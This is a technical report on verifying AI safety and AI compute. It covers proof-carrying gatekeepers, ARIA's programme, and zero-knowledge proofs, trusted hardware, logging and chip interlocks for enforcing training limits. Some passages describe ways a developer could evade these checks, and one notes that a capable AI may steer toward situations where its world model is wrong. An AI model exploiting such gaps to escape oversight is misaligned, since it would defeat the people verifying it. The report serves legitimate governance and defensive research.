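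The networks in advanced AI systems are far too large for existing tools to verify. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a maintainer of Hypothesis, a widely used software-testing library, said that even a small model with a few billion parameters was "wildly larger" than anything formal tools could usefully verify. One common technique calculates the range of values that each part of a network can take and passes these ranges on to the next layer, but the ranges quickly become too wide. For example, subtracting a number between 0 and 1 from itself always gives 0, but a method that uses only ranges gives a result between −1 and 1. If each layer doubled the excess width, thirty layers would multiply it by about a billion. Treating a computer's rounded numbers as exact simplifies the calculation, but the proof then applies to a different network from the one the computer runs.

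Tegmark prefers not to prove properties of the weights directly. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he described software that works out what algorithm a trained network has learned, rewrites it as ordinary Python code, and then proves the code correct in Dafny. His example, which he called a toy, was a network that adds numbers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) illustrates the limits of this approach by noting that a physicist can usually write down an algorithm for steering a rocket, but not one for how she recognises her mother. People also cannot write down algorithms for much of what makes general-purpose models useful.

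Certified controllers exist for systems whose surroundings people understand well. Engineers have written world models by hand for aircraft controllers and for some functions of self-driving cars. For anything much larger, Ammann hopes to use "neural certificates", in which a trained network takes the place of the tank's formula V. The AI finds the network, which is the hard part, and a small checker confirms that it satisfies the necessary conditions. But the checker has to confirm them for every state the system can reach, so the certificate too is limited to the size of network that tools can verify. Ammann acknowledges that a conventional proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach. A general-purpose assistant is a harder case than a grid, which obeys known equations, because the assistant has to deal with whatever its users bring to it.

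### ARIA's programme

ARIA set out to build the complete gatekeeper workflow. Its £59m programme originally had three parts, covering tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to produce verifiable AI systems, and applications. In the original thesis, Dalrymple aimed to show that a certified system could outperform existing operations in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full use might be worth billions of pounds.

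ARIA planned to give the machine learning work to a single non-profit organisation. Its *TA2 Phase 1 Programme Solicitation Call* (2025) offered up to five teams a total of £1m to prepare proposals. The *TA2 Phase 2 Programme Solicitation Call* (2025) then invited bids by 1 October for one £18m grant. In November, Dalrymple said in an interview with ARIA that the agency had stopped the selection. He thought it more likely than not that no team would have succeeded, and expected frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon without ARIA's money.

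ARIA later dropped its planned funding call for applications that control physical equipment. The agency explained on its programme page that it had originally aimed to show a much less risky way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. It added that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director and published a new thesis in May 2026. In it, Ammann moves the £18m into tools, makes cybersecurity the first application, and considers timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before. A funding call open until 1 July was for some teams to build and verify security-critical software and others to attack it. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration had been a verified firewall for the internet connections on which power and water systems now depend.

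The tools are meant for many AI agents working in parallel. Ammann envisages a database that stores programs, specifications and proofs, and can require a proof before accepting a change. Any theorem in the database would then be true, if the checker and its axioms were sound. People would spend their time on the specifications and assumptions, where mistakes would do the most damage. The programme is due to end in late 2027. One of the open questions Ammann lists is how far AI agents will remain reliable and steerable.

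ARIA abandoned the harder demonstration before anyone had attempted it, so the change of plan is not evidence that certified control of a power grid is impossible. But the programme no longer tests its original claim that powerful AI can do valuable work inside a gatekeeper. A verified firewall would make a data centre harder to break into but would not constrain the AI model inside.

### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

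Dickson (2024) argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and give no strong guarantees about the physical world. His example was the craft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers had formally verified that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only around 20 per cent of the risk, so the proof did not address most of it.

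Biology is even harder to simulate. Dickson cited a 2022 simulation of 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and noted that a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect simulator, somebody would have to measure the body's starting state. Google researchers who mapped a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

Omohundro replied that a proof can set limits on a system's behaviour without simulating it. For example, the equations for a weight on a spring imply that its total energy stays constant, which permanently limits its movement. Nobody has to calculate its path to show this. The tank's certificate works in a similar way. This answers Dickson where such a shortcut exists, but another participant in the discussion thought it highly unlikely that anyone would find one for a complex neural network with something like a mind.

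Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out elaborate dangerous plans must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. The first reply is sound, but the second shows only that some system could make the predictions, and the model might be another neural network that nobody can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that models of human behaviour may have to sacrifice either accuracy or intelligibility.

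Research on learned models shows signs of progress. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites work in which researchers could measure the error a model introduces by simplifying its surroundings. But in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that predictive accuracy alone does not make a world model safe, because errors can also enter through observations, memory and the execution of actions.

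Safety proofs are harder to rely on when there is an adversary. Omohundro compared guaranteed safe AI to bridge-building, where engineers follow written rules and collapses are rare. A critic answered that the rules work for people who want the bridge to stand, and that a designer could follow them all and still make it fall. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would not withstand powerful adversaries, and proposed proofs that cover every action available to a specified class of attacker. Someone would still have to specify that class correctly for those proofs to hold against real attackers. The (1 − ε)^n formula has a similar weakness, since a capable AI pursuing a goal may steer towards the situations where the world model is wrong.

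Dickson's objection therefore still applies to an AI system that acts freely among people. It is much weaker for a scheduler in a data centre, or for any other machine whose designers can limit what it encounters.

### Whether anyone can specify harm

Even with a perfect world model, people would still have to specify what must not happen. Dickson considered a chatbot that must never spread misinformation. A rule against false statements would not be enough, because a genuine photograph can mislead when someone posts it out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is vague, and that measurable substitutes for it may fail once an AI system starts optimising for them. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls formally expressing what people want a grand challenge even for ordinary software.

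Proponents of the framework reply that other approaches to AI safety need specifications too, and that AI can help to write and criticise them. They add that specifying a whole system can be easier than specifying its parts. For example, engineers can specify that a car must not hit anything, even though nobody can formally define what counts as a pedestrian in every camera image.

The dispute over DNA synthesis shows which specifications are realistic. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of an AI system that could verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Dickson attacked this proposal, and the speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* said it would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also proposes a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. Omohundro defended something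 close to this, a machine that makes only sequences carrying a digital signature from an authorised body. Engineers can specify that condition exactly, but the proof then shows only that the machine obeys the authority, and people still have to decide which sequences are safe.

The objection defeats proofs that an AI will never do harm, at least for now. It does not affect proofs that a machine will act only with permission or stay under a numerical limit, and many rules that rivals might agree on take one of these forms. How parties who disagree could settle on a specification is a political question.

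### Limits of computation, time and usefulness

Some critics cite mathematical limits on verification. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports a proof that even simplified forms of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem for gatekeepers. Omohundro replies to such arguments that engineers do not need to verify every program, because they can design programs to be verifiable. This is a good answer. A gatekeeper that sometimes rejects a safe program because it cannot find a proof is still safe, but it is less useful, and if it blocks enough good decisions, its operator will want to switch it off.

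Dickson also predicted that AI would give major help with formal verification only once it was superintelligent, which would be too late. He accepted that AI was getting better at proving theorems, but expected modelling and specification to be the hard part. Events so far have supported this distinction between proving and modelling. ARIA cancelled its machine-learning grant partly because general models were improving so fast, and Ammann's new thesis starts with software, where modelling is easiest.

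*Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that competition will lead somebody to deploy unverified systems, because conventional software that people can verify will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Dalrymple had planned to answer this objection experimentally, with certified controllers that outperform existing ones in real industries. ARIA has cancelled the funding call that might have produced those controllers, and the objection remains unanswered.

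### From the proof to the machine

Even with a good world model, a sound proof does not by itself meet the condition of authenticity. Dickson asked how the buyer of a DNA synthesiser could know that the device on the bench matches the one in the proof and has no hidden backdoor or faulty transistor. This is harder for a chatbot on the internet, because the user never sees the computer. Dickson concluded that such proofs would need intensive, continuous physical inspection, which AI companies were unlikely to accept.

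*Containment Verification* has the same gap inside a single computer. Its central theorem is about a mathematical model of the containment layer, and no formal proof shows that the running Python program matches that model with respect to timing, concurrent operations or hardware faults.

In reply, Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending the proofs to the hardware. They would build sensors, memory and processors from simple components, each with a proof based on physics, and have the hardware erase its cryptographic keys if anyone tampered with it. Omohundro compares the core of this design to the Secure Enclave, the protected chip component in Apple's devices, with provably effective tamper detection added. Such protection matters because, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware.

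No one has yet built the complete chain of verified components, and the proof that a tamper sensor works will depend on a model of what an attacker can do. Dickson is right on this point, and a rival who has checked every line of the proof still needs separate evidence about the machine.

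## Evidence about which computations were run

A company with a valid safety certificate for one AI model could still run a different one, or secretly train a larger model on the same machines. A rival could detect this by inspecting the weights, the training data and every chip, but few companies or governments would allow that. Other kinds of evidence let the company keep its secrets. It can give a mathematical proof about a computation, use chips that sign statements about the software they run, or keep records that it cannot alter later and have a secure facility rerun a random sample of the recorded computations.

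In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang wrote in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that limits on training computation still depended on developers' own figures, because there was no technical way to verify training.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights. The prover first publishes a short fingerprint of the weights, called a commitment, and can later prove facts about the weights with that fingerprint.

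The parties then express the model's computation as a long list of equations, known as a circuit. The equations use whole numbers that wrap round at a very large prime, as hours wrap round at twelve. AI models usually compute with rounded decimals, so the developer first has to convert the model to whole numbers. Additions and multiplications are easy to express in these equations. For other functions, the parties write out a table of inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used appears in the table.

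Next, the prover runs the model, keeps every intermediate value and proves that the values satisfy the equations. Neural networks mostly add up products of weights and inputs, and a protocol called sumcheck can prove such sums. Take a tiny model with weights 3 and 5 that receives the inputs 2 and 4. Its output should be 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. The line w(t) = 3 + 2t passes through both weights, since it gives 3 at t = 0 and 5 at t = 1. The line x(t) = 2 + 2t does the same for the inputs. Multiplying the two lines gives

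g(t) = (3 + 2t)(2 + 2t) = 6 + 10t + 4t²

and g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 20 = 26, the model's output.

The prover sends the verifier this formula and claims an output of 26. The verifier confirms that g(0) + g(1) is 26, picks a random value of t, say 7, and asks for w(7). The commitment forces the prover to give the true value, 17. The verifier computes x(7) itself, gets 16, and finds that 17 × 16 and g(7) are both 272.

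A prover who claimed 27 would have to send a different formula. Two different formulas of this type agree at at most two values of t, and many systems choose t from roughly 10⁷⁶ possibilities, so the random choice would almost certainly expose the lie. Each round of sumcheck halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 products takes twelve rounds. The value 17 reveals some information about the weights, so full zero-knowledge systems hide it with random masks.

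This exchange convinces only the verifier who picked t. To make the proof publicly verifiable, the prover can instead calculate t from a hash of all the messages so far.

The root of trust is mostly mathematical. Each verifier relies on the commitment scheme being secure, on its own checking program, and on the equations describing the model correctly. Some commitment schemes need secret random numbers that somebody must generate and then destroy. Rivals can generate them jointly, and the scheme is then safe if at least one participant destroys its share.

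### What the proofs cost

Checking a proof usually takes between milliseconds and seconds, but generating one is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects published performance figures and adds new measurements of six proof-generating programs. The table shows a selection. Text length is in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and slowdown is relative to running the same computation without a proof. Xia and colleagues measured the single layer and the fine-tuning step. The other figures come from each system's developers.

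| What the proof covers | Weights in the model | Proving time | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds | Not given |
| One layer of a model, 2,048 tokens | 7 billion | 48 seconds | 249 times |
| Generating text | 270 million | 86 tokens a minute | About 24 to 1,000 times |
| One fine-tuning step, 2,048 tokens | 7 billion | 253 seconds | 11,100 times |
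| Score on a 512-token test, main operations only | 13 billion | 131 seconds | Not given |
| Generating text (a company's claim) | 31 billion | 53 tokens a second | Not given |

The systems ran on different hardware with different security settings, so the rows are not directly comparable. The last row comes from a company blog post that has not been peer-reviewed. The company claims 37 times the speed of the 270-million-weight system on a model more than a hundred times as large. Independent confirmation would considerably change the outlook for proofs of inference.

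Older estimates can overstate how long proofs take. *DiFR* (2025) repeats a calculation that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-weight model would take about 18 days. That calculation assumes a separate proof for every token, but newer systems avoid much of the repetition by proving a whole answer at once.

Proofs are slow partly because AI chips are built for 8- or 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The prover must also account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-weight model required about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total, and that the work fit on one chip only because the program handled the layers one at a time.

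Protocols that take less computation give weaker evidence about what was run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a full zero-knowledge proof for a 7-billion-weight model, which took 388 seconds, with a scheme that commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals only those along a path through the network. The scheme also reveals the weights along that path, so a developer would lose a little confidentiality with every check.

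Proof of training is much harder. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines it as showing that a model was trained correctly on a committed dataset, without revealing anything else about the model or the dataset. Existing protocols prove every step from the starting data to the final model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such protocol needs about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network that is small by current standards. The fine-tuning step in the table is also an easy case, because it adjusts only a small add-on to the model.

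If proving a run of 10²⁶ operations took 1,000 times as long as the run, a cluster that trained the model in 290 days would need almost 800 years to produce the proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues still argue that zero-knowledge verification of frontier training is possible. As Xia and colleagues describe their design, machines commit to data during training, and physical taps or specially secured network cards monitor the traffic between them. The design therefore needs much of the same equipment as logging. Xia and colleagues cite the paper under a more cautious title that refers to "proposals and challenges".

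A valid proof can also establish less than a verifier expects. A provider could choose the weights of a nominally large model so that it does only the work of a much smaller one, and the proof would still pass. Xia and colleagues also found that one version of a system's public code accepted proofs after someone had altered the weights, because the code did not tie the weights' values to the claim. Rivals would have to examine each system's code as carefully as the theory behind it.

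### Confidential computing

Confidential computing relies on a protected area of a processor, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the version in NVIDIA's H100 AI chip. The chip checks the signature on its firmware, the low-level software that operates it, and then reports what it has loaded. A protected area in the computer's main processor checks that report. A remote verifier can include a new random number in each request so that the operator cannot reuse an old report.

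An audit can also run inside the protected area. Suppose a government wants to test a model with 500 secret questions about weapons, and the developer wants to keep the model's weights secret. They agree on a program that runs the test and releases only the score. Each side gets an attestation that the protected area is running this program, then sends its questions or weights, encrypted so that only the protected area can read them. Ansari writes that the same method could in principle show that a training run did not use a prohibited dataset or that it stayed below a limit on computation.

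Anyone who accepts the result has to trust the keys held by NVIDIA and by the maker of the main processor, usually Intel or AMD. All three companies are American, so a Chinese verifier would have to trust keys held in a rival's jurisdiction. An American verifier would have the same problem with Chinese chips.

Researchers have repeatedly defeated the protections in earlier hardware of this kind. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because no chip will resist every attack by a state that physically controls it. Some flaws are also impractical to repair. For example, if mathematicians break a cryptographic method built into the circuits, the owner has to replace the chip.

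Confidential computing adds much less overhead than a zero-knowledge proof. Xia and colleagues call such hardware fast but do not measure its speed. They cite a system that saves intermediate values during fine-tuning and later reruns randomly chosen parts in trusted hardware. The system added 11 to 36 per cent overhead to training. For a model with 14 billion weights, it also stored 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples, or roughly 90 to 150 megabytes per example.

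Large training runs are harder to verify. Ansari, drawing on an earlier report on flexHEG, states that protected environments on AI chips do not yet support work spread over several chips, whereas frontier training uses thousands. According to that earlier report, NVIDIA had suggested adding support in its next generation, so the limit may already be out of date. Even so, Ansari judges that attestation strong enough for governing AI chips still needs research and development.

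### Logging and recomputation

A regime can also record what goes in and out of a data centre and check some of the records later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives a detailed design for the recording. A gateway sits on every cable between the cluster and the outside world. It groups the passing data into blocks and sends the verifier a hash of each block, while the operator keeps the original data. The verifier cannot reconstruct the data from the hashes, but when it checks a record it can tell whether the operator has changed it, because the hash would no longer match.

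Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and the operator must produce the data behind them. Suppose each hash covers 150 network messages, each carrying one token of an answer. If the answer to one user's question is 120 tokens long and the answer to the next user's is 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The operator sends both questions to a secure facility, along with the model and its settings. The facility generates the answers again, packs them into messages in the same way and calculates the hash. If it matches the original, the cluster very probably did the work the operator claimed. The verifier only needs to learn whether the hashes matched and whether the work complied with the rules.

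This arrangement is meant to stop the operator from getting the results of a hidden training run out of the cluster. If the operator hid pieces of a secret model in its answers to users, those answers would differ from the rerun. The arrangement does not directly detect the training itself, which need not send anything out. Verifiers can also look for computing time that is unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues suggest using power meters and similar sensors to estimate the total work the chips did, then checking whether the declared work adds up to that amount. They list predicting the power and chip time that a given job should need as an open problem.

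*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates storage costs for 100,000 chips used only to answer users. Over a year, the verifier would store about 200 petabytes (200 million gigabytes) of hashes, and the operator about 1,260 petabytes of original data. Hard drives for the operator's share would cost about €22.5m, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. Recording several messages in each hash and compressing the data would greatly reduce the storage needed. The cost estimates do not include the facility that reruns the work. The paper also estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration gateway in a few months.

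The gateway's root of trust is physical, consisting of its optical splitters and the absence of any other route out of the building. The facility is harder to agree on because it handles the operator's weights and its users' data. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes disconnecting the facility from all outside networks. The design separates the powerful computers that rerun the work from a few simple components that calculate hashes, compare them and control what leaves the building. Rivals then have to examine only the simple components closely. MIRI treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback that might replace the facility if the technology matures.

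Harack and colleagues thought in 2025 that if governments made a serious effort, they could have hardware for checking computations in data centres, and one data centre that all parties had verified, within a few years. Baker and colleagues warn that cheats will probably be able to get round both on-chip and off-chip systems until researchers make substantial progress on the open technical problems.

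### Rounding and tolerances

A faithful rerun may still differ slightly from the original because of rounding. On a machine that keeps only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If the machine adds the two fours first, 1,000 + 8 gives 1,010. An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can depend on the type of chip, the software version and how many users' questions it processes together. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then be different.

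A verifier can allow for this by setting a tolerance. It reruns honest work many times on the permitted hardware, measures how much the results vary and accepts any difference within that range. *SciCheck* (2026) does something similar for training. The developer saves the weights at the start and end of each short segment of the run, and publishes a hash of these checkpoints. The segments to be checked depend on a random number that does not exist until after the hash is public. The verifier reruns each chosen segment and calculates

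error = distance between the rerun's final weights and the claimed ones ÷ distance the weights moved during the segment

If the weights moved 10 units and the rerun ended 0.05 units from the claimed result, the error is 0.5 per cent. Dividing by the movement matters because the same gap would be much more suspicious in a segment where the weights moved only 0.1 units.

A looser tolerance makes false accusations less likely but gives a dishonest operator more room to hide information. If honest records fail one check in a thousand, a verifier who makes 300 checks has a 26 per cent chance of accusing an honest operator at least once. If the tolerance is loosened so that they fail only one check in ten thousand, the chance falls to 3 per cent. Baker and colleagues add that developers might design code or data to deceive a verifier who reruns only part of a job, and that reliable tests for this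 do not yet exist.

Exact matching may be possible for inference. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran models repeatedly on rented NVIDIA chips, keeping the chip type, software, number format, chip arrangement and number of simultaneous questions fixed. The results were identical to the last bit, even on different chips of the same type, except in a few routines where parallel parts of the chip add to a total in whatever order they finish.

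An operator who recorded these settings could therefore no longer blame a discrepancy on rounding. Most of the settings rarely change, and recording the number of simultaneous questions adds one whole number to each record. Cankaya also wrote software that reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor, and used it to predict the results of a complete pass through a 4-billion-weight model. A verifier could use such software without owning the same chips as the operator. The experiments covered only inference, so for now verifiers of training must allow for small discrepancies.

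### How many records to check

Sampling works well when a violation affects many records. If a fraction p of the records are false, and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 1 per cent of the records are false, 300 checks find at least one with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. This holds whether there are a million records or a billion. If only one record in a million is false, 300 checks have a 0.03 per cent chance of finding one, and the verifier would need about three million checks for a 95 per cent chance.

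The formula assumes that a false record always fails when someone checks it. If the tolerance is so loose that half of the false records pass, 300 checks find a 1 per cent violation only 78 per cent of the time.

This method suits a limit of 10²⁶ operations. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed and busy 40 per cent of the time, performs about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations a year. A forbidden run would take up about 8 per cent of that. If each record covers the same amount of work, the operator would have to falsify about 8 per cent of the year's records to hide the run, and 50 random checks would expose this with a probability of about 98 per cent. The operator could use the whole data centre and finish in 29 days, but every record from that period would then be false, and verifiers who spread their 50 checks evenly over the year would check about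 four of them.

A regime that covers more chips needs more checks. Among ten million such chips, the same run would be less than 0.1 per cent of the year's work, and verifiers would need nearly 3,800 checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

Rerunning the samples also takes time. A segment that kept 10,000 chips busy for one minute would take a facility with 100 similar chips 100 minutes to rerun, if the facility could divide the work efficiently. Fifty such segments would take about three and a half days, and 300 would take three weeks.

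Sampling suits rules about how a data centre uses most of its capacity, such as a cap on training or a promise to use certain chips only for inference. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a way to check such a promise without identifying each job. It argues that inference work naturally has a property it calls compartmentalization, but frontier training cannot. Verifiers would test for that property without examining confidential details.

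Sampling does not suit a rule that a single act can break. If a model must never give anyone instructions for making a pathogen, one such answer among a billion is a violation, and 300 checks would almost certainly miss it. Enforcing such a rule requires a mechanism that examines every answer before it leaves, such as a gatekeeper or a device like flexHEG.

### From a certificate to the deployed model

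Evidence about computations can connect a safety result to the model people use. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights, and the evaluator attaches its result to that commitment instead of to a product name. When the model later answers a user, the developer supplies evidence that the answer came from weights with the same commitment. If the developer has substituted another model, the commitments will not match.

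The developer must commit to the model's weights before it sees the test, or it could train the model to pass. In the system built by Liang and colleagues, the auditor chooses how to score the model, the developer commits to the weights, and the auditor then chooses the test material. The developer returns a score with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model achieved it. The score might measure how the model handles dangerous requests, for example. The proof covers only the finished model, so the computation required does not depend on how long training took, but the proof also does not show whether the developer kept to a limit on training. The developer sees the test material, so the auditor needs new questions for each audit. An audit inside a protected environment can keep the questions secret.

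Each of the three methods can supply the evidence from the deployed model. In *NanoZK* (2026), the developer proves each layer of the computation separately, and the verifier checks that the commitment to the weights matches the developer's announced model. With confidential computing, the protected area can hash the weights as it loads them and include the hash in its signed report. With logging, the secure facility recomputes a sample of real answers using the committed weights.

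A safety proof must also be linked to the program in use. If engineers have proved that a gatekeeper program blocks forbidden actions, attestation can show that the data centre has loaded that exact program, but not that the program's sensors work or that every command passes through it.

Developers often alter a model after testing it, which makes it harder to match the deployed model to the tested one. They may store the weights in a shorter number format to save memory, which changes any ordinary hash of the weights. The whole-number copy used in a zero-knowledge proof also differs slightly from the model users normally get. The developer can have the final version tested or prove how it derived one version from the other. A certificate should also cover instructions and software tools added to the model, since these can change its behaviour without changing the weights.

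The connection can extend back to training. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a record of a training run that includes a fingerprint of the weights at each stage. An ordinary hash shows only whether two files are identical, but this fingerprint has a geometric structure that is meant to let later verifiers link a saved model to the run it came from. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to the training data and the weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can later request any calculation on the data and weights, with a proof that the result is correct. If such a chain were complete, a user's verifier could check that an answer came from a model that passed its tests and whose training stayed within the limit. At present the training link is the weakest, because full proofs require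 too much computation for frontier models.

The table scores the three methods on the six conditions of multi-party verifiability, assuming that each works as its designers intend.

| Condition | Zero-knowledge proofs | Confidential computing | Logging and recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Yes, if the prover can afford the proof | Yes, on chips that support it | Yes with exact matching, otherwise depends on the tolerance |
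| Soundness | Yes | While the keys and hardware are secure | For violations that affect many records |
| Confidentiality | Yes | While the hardware is secure | While the facility is secure |
| Authenticity | For each answer that comes with a proof | While the keys and hardware are secure | For the records in the sample |
| Independence | Yes | No, all verifiers rely on the chip makers' keys | If each side can check the gateway and the facility for itself |
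| Coverage | No | No | Declared data centres only |

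## Rules built into chips, and the chips outside them

Zero-knowledge proofs, attestation and logs can reveal that a company has trained a forbidden model, but mostly afterwards. A device beside each AI chip could stop a forbidden training run before it finished. The most detailed design for such a device is the flexHEG, which Dalrymple conceived. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the first part of a three-part report for ARIA, divides the device into a small processor and a tamper-proof case. A flexHEG would have no effect on chips that lack one, so a regime would also need ways to find those chips.

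### The processor, the enclosure and the interlock

The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside it. It can read the data and instructions that go in and out, and some of the chip's memory. It checks these against the rules and signs statements about the result with its own private key. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out that such a processor can be much simpler than an AI chip, so its makers could publish the design without giving away trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be about as powerful as one of the 192 processing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, which would let it repeat a sample of the AI chip's calculations and compare the answers.

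The secure enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. A fine conductor runs back and forth through its wall, and sensors detect the electrical change if someone cuts or drills through it. The device then erases its private keys so nobody can use it to sign false statements. It could also destroy the AI chip, for example by discharging capacitors into it. Petrie and Aarne suggest a battery to keep the sensors working when the power is off. The sensors would be separate from the guarantee processor so nobody could trigger them remotely.

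The enclosure also has to let cooling air or liquid through its wall, because an AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four products held the top rating under the American standard for protecting cryptographic processors. No one had publicly broken any of them, although attackers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne nevertheless think states can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, at a cost per device that they find hard to estimate. That cost matters because a cheat who wants to train a large model has to defeat thousands of enclosures, whereas a spy who wants to steal a model may need to open only one.

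In the strongest design, all data to or from the AI chip must pass through a component called an interlock. When the interlock closes, the chip can't send or receive anything. Engineers wouldn't need to trust the chip's internal workings, or even know much about them, so they could adapt the interlock to new chips fairly quickly. A promising place for it is the network card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Data centres can already replace these cards, and Amazon uses its own. An interlock there could monitor traffic between servers but not between chips inside one server.

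### From an agreement to a halted training run

Suppose ten governments agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Engineers turn the rule into a program for the guarantee processor. Each government that approves the program signs it with a private key. The processor stores the matching public keys and installs the program only if it comes with enough valid signatures, say seven out of ten.

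An operator might prefer to keep the old program. To prevent this, each chip could require a new licence every three months, stating the oldest version of the program it may run. The chip would stop working if the licence ran out or the program was older than the licence allowed. Someone could carry the licence into the building on a memory stick, so the chip would not need an internet connection.

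At the start of a run, the operator switches the chips off and on again to clear their memory. Each interlock takes a new identity number and sets its counter to zero. The guarantee processors then exchange encryption keys, so only chips in the declared cluster can read one another's data. Each interlock logs the operations of every chip whose work could have influenced the data it holds, and attaches this log to everything it sends.

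The log prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its own result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The log records each chip's operations separately, 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, so A's interlock can compute the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips the log would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange during training.

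As in the earlier example, a cluster of 10,000 chips reaches the limit of 10²⁶ operations after about 290 days, and the interlocks then close and stop the run. If the developer finishes below the limit, the guarantee processors can sign a certificate that training used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, without disclosing the exact number.

The developer might try to save the half-trained model and load it into a "new" run as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne would therefore require an auditor's approval for outside data, or evidence that the data had existed for some months, such as an old entry in a public blockchain. With a three-month delay, a developer who chained runs this way would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ operations. The interlock could let in small amounts of unexplained data as long as it recorded how much.

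This scheme assumes that each interlock has an accurate count of its own chip's operations. The count might come from counters already in the chip, from the chip's instructions or from its power use. Ansari considers the existing counters weak evidence against a determined cheat, because engineers designed them for debugging and anyone who controls the firmware can access them. Petrie and Aarne would prefer the guarantee processor to log every operation the chip reports performing and rerun a random sample of them. They acknowledge that this needs significant research.

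### Detecting a violation and preventing one

The same hardware could be set to report violations instead of blocking them. The chip would run any program, and its owner could ask for a signed statement about what it had run. This is easier to build. Inspectors only need an enclosure that shows signs of tampering, and operators can install new rules when they like, because each statement specifies which rules it covers. A chip that blocks violations needs an enclosure that disables it before an intruder can get around the rules, and its operators must be unable to refuse updates.

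Petrie and colleagues argue that prevention could work against actors that punishment fails to deter. A terrorist group may not care about punishment, and a powerful state may be able to withstand it. But a state that makes its own chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing new ones without the device.

But mistakes do more harm in a preventive system, because a false alarm can halt a data centre, whereas in a reporting system it leads to questions. To protect owners, the parties might guarantee a basic set of permitted uses that no update could remove. If attackers later found a flaw in those basic rules, however, nobody could repair it without the owners' cooperation.

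Dalrymple originally wanted devices that would enforce the agreed rules by themselves, without reporting their location or activity to any authority. Petrie and colleagues, Dalrymple among them, concluded that this was probably infeasible for early versions. It would require almost flawless hardware and software, and many safety rules are too vague for a chip to check. Some rules also depend on the user's intent. If an AI system searches a bank's software for weaknesses, the computation looks the same whether the user plans to repair or exploit them. A cap on the number of operations avoids this problem because the chip only has to count them.

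### Cost, speed and time

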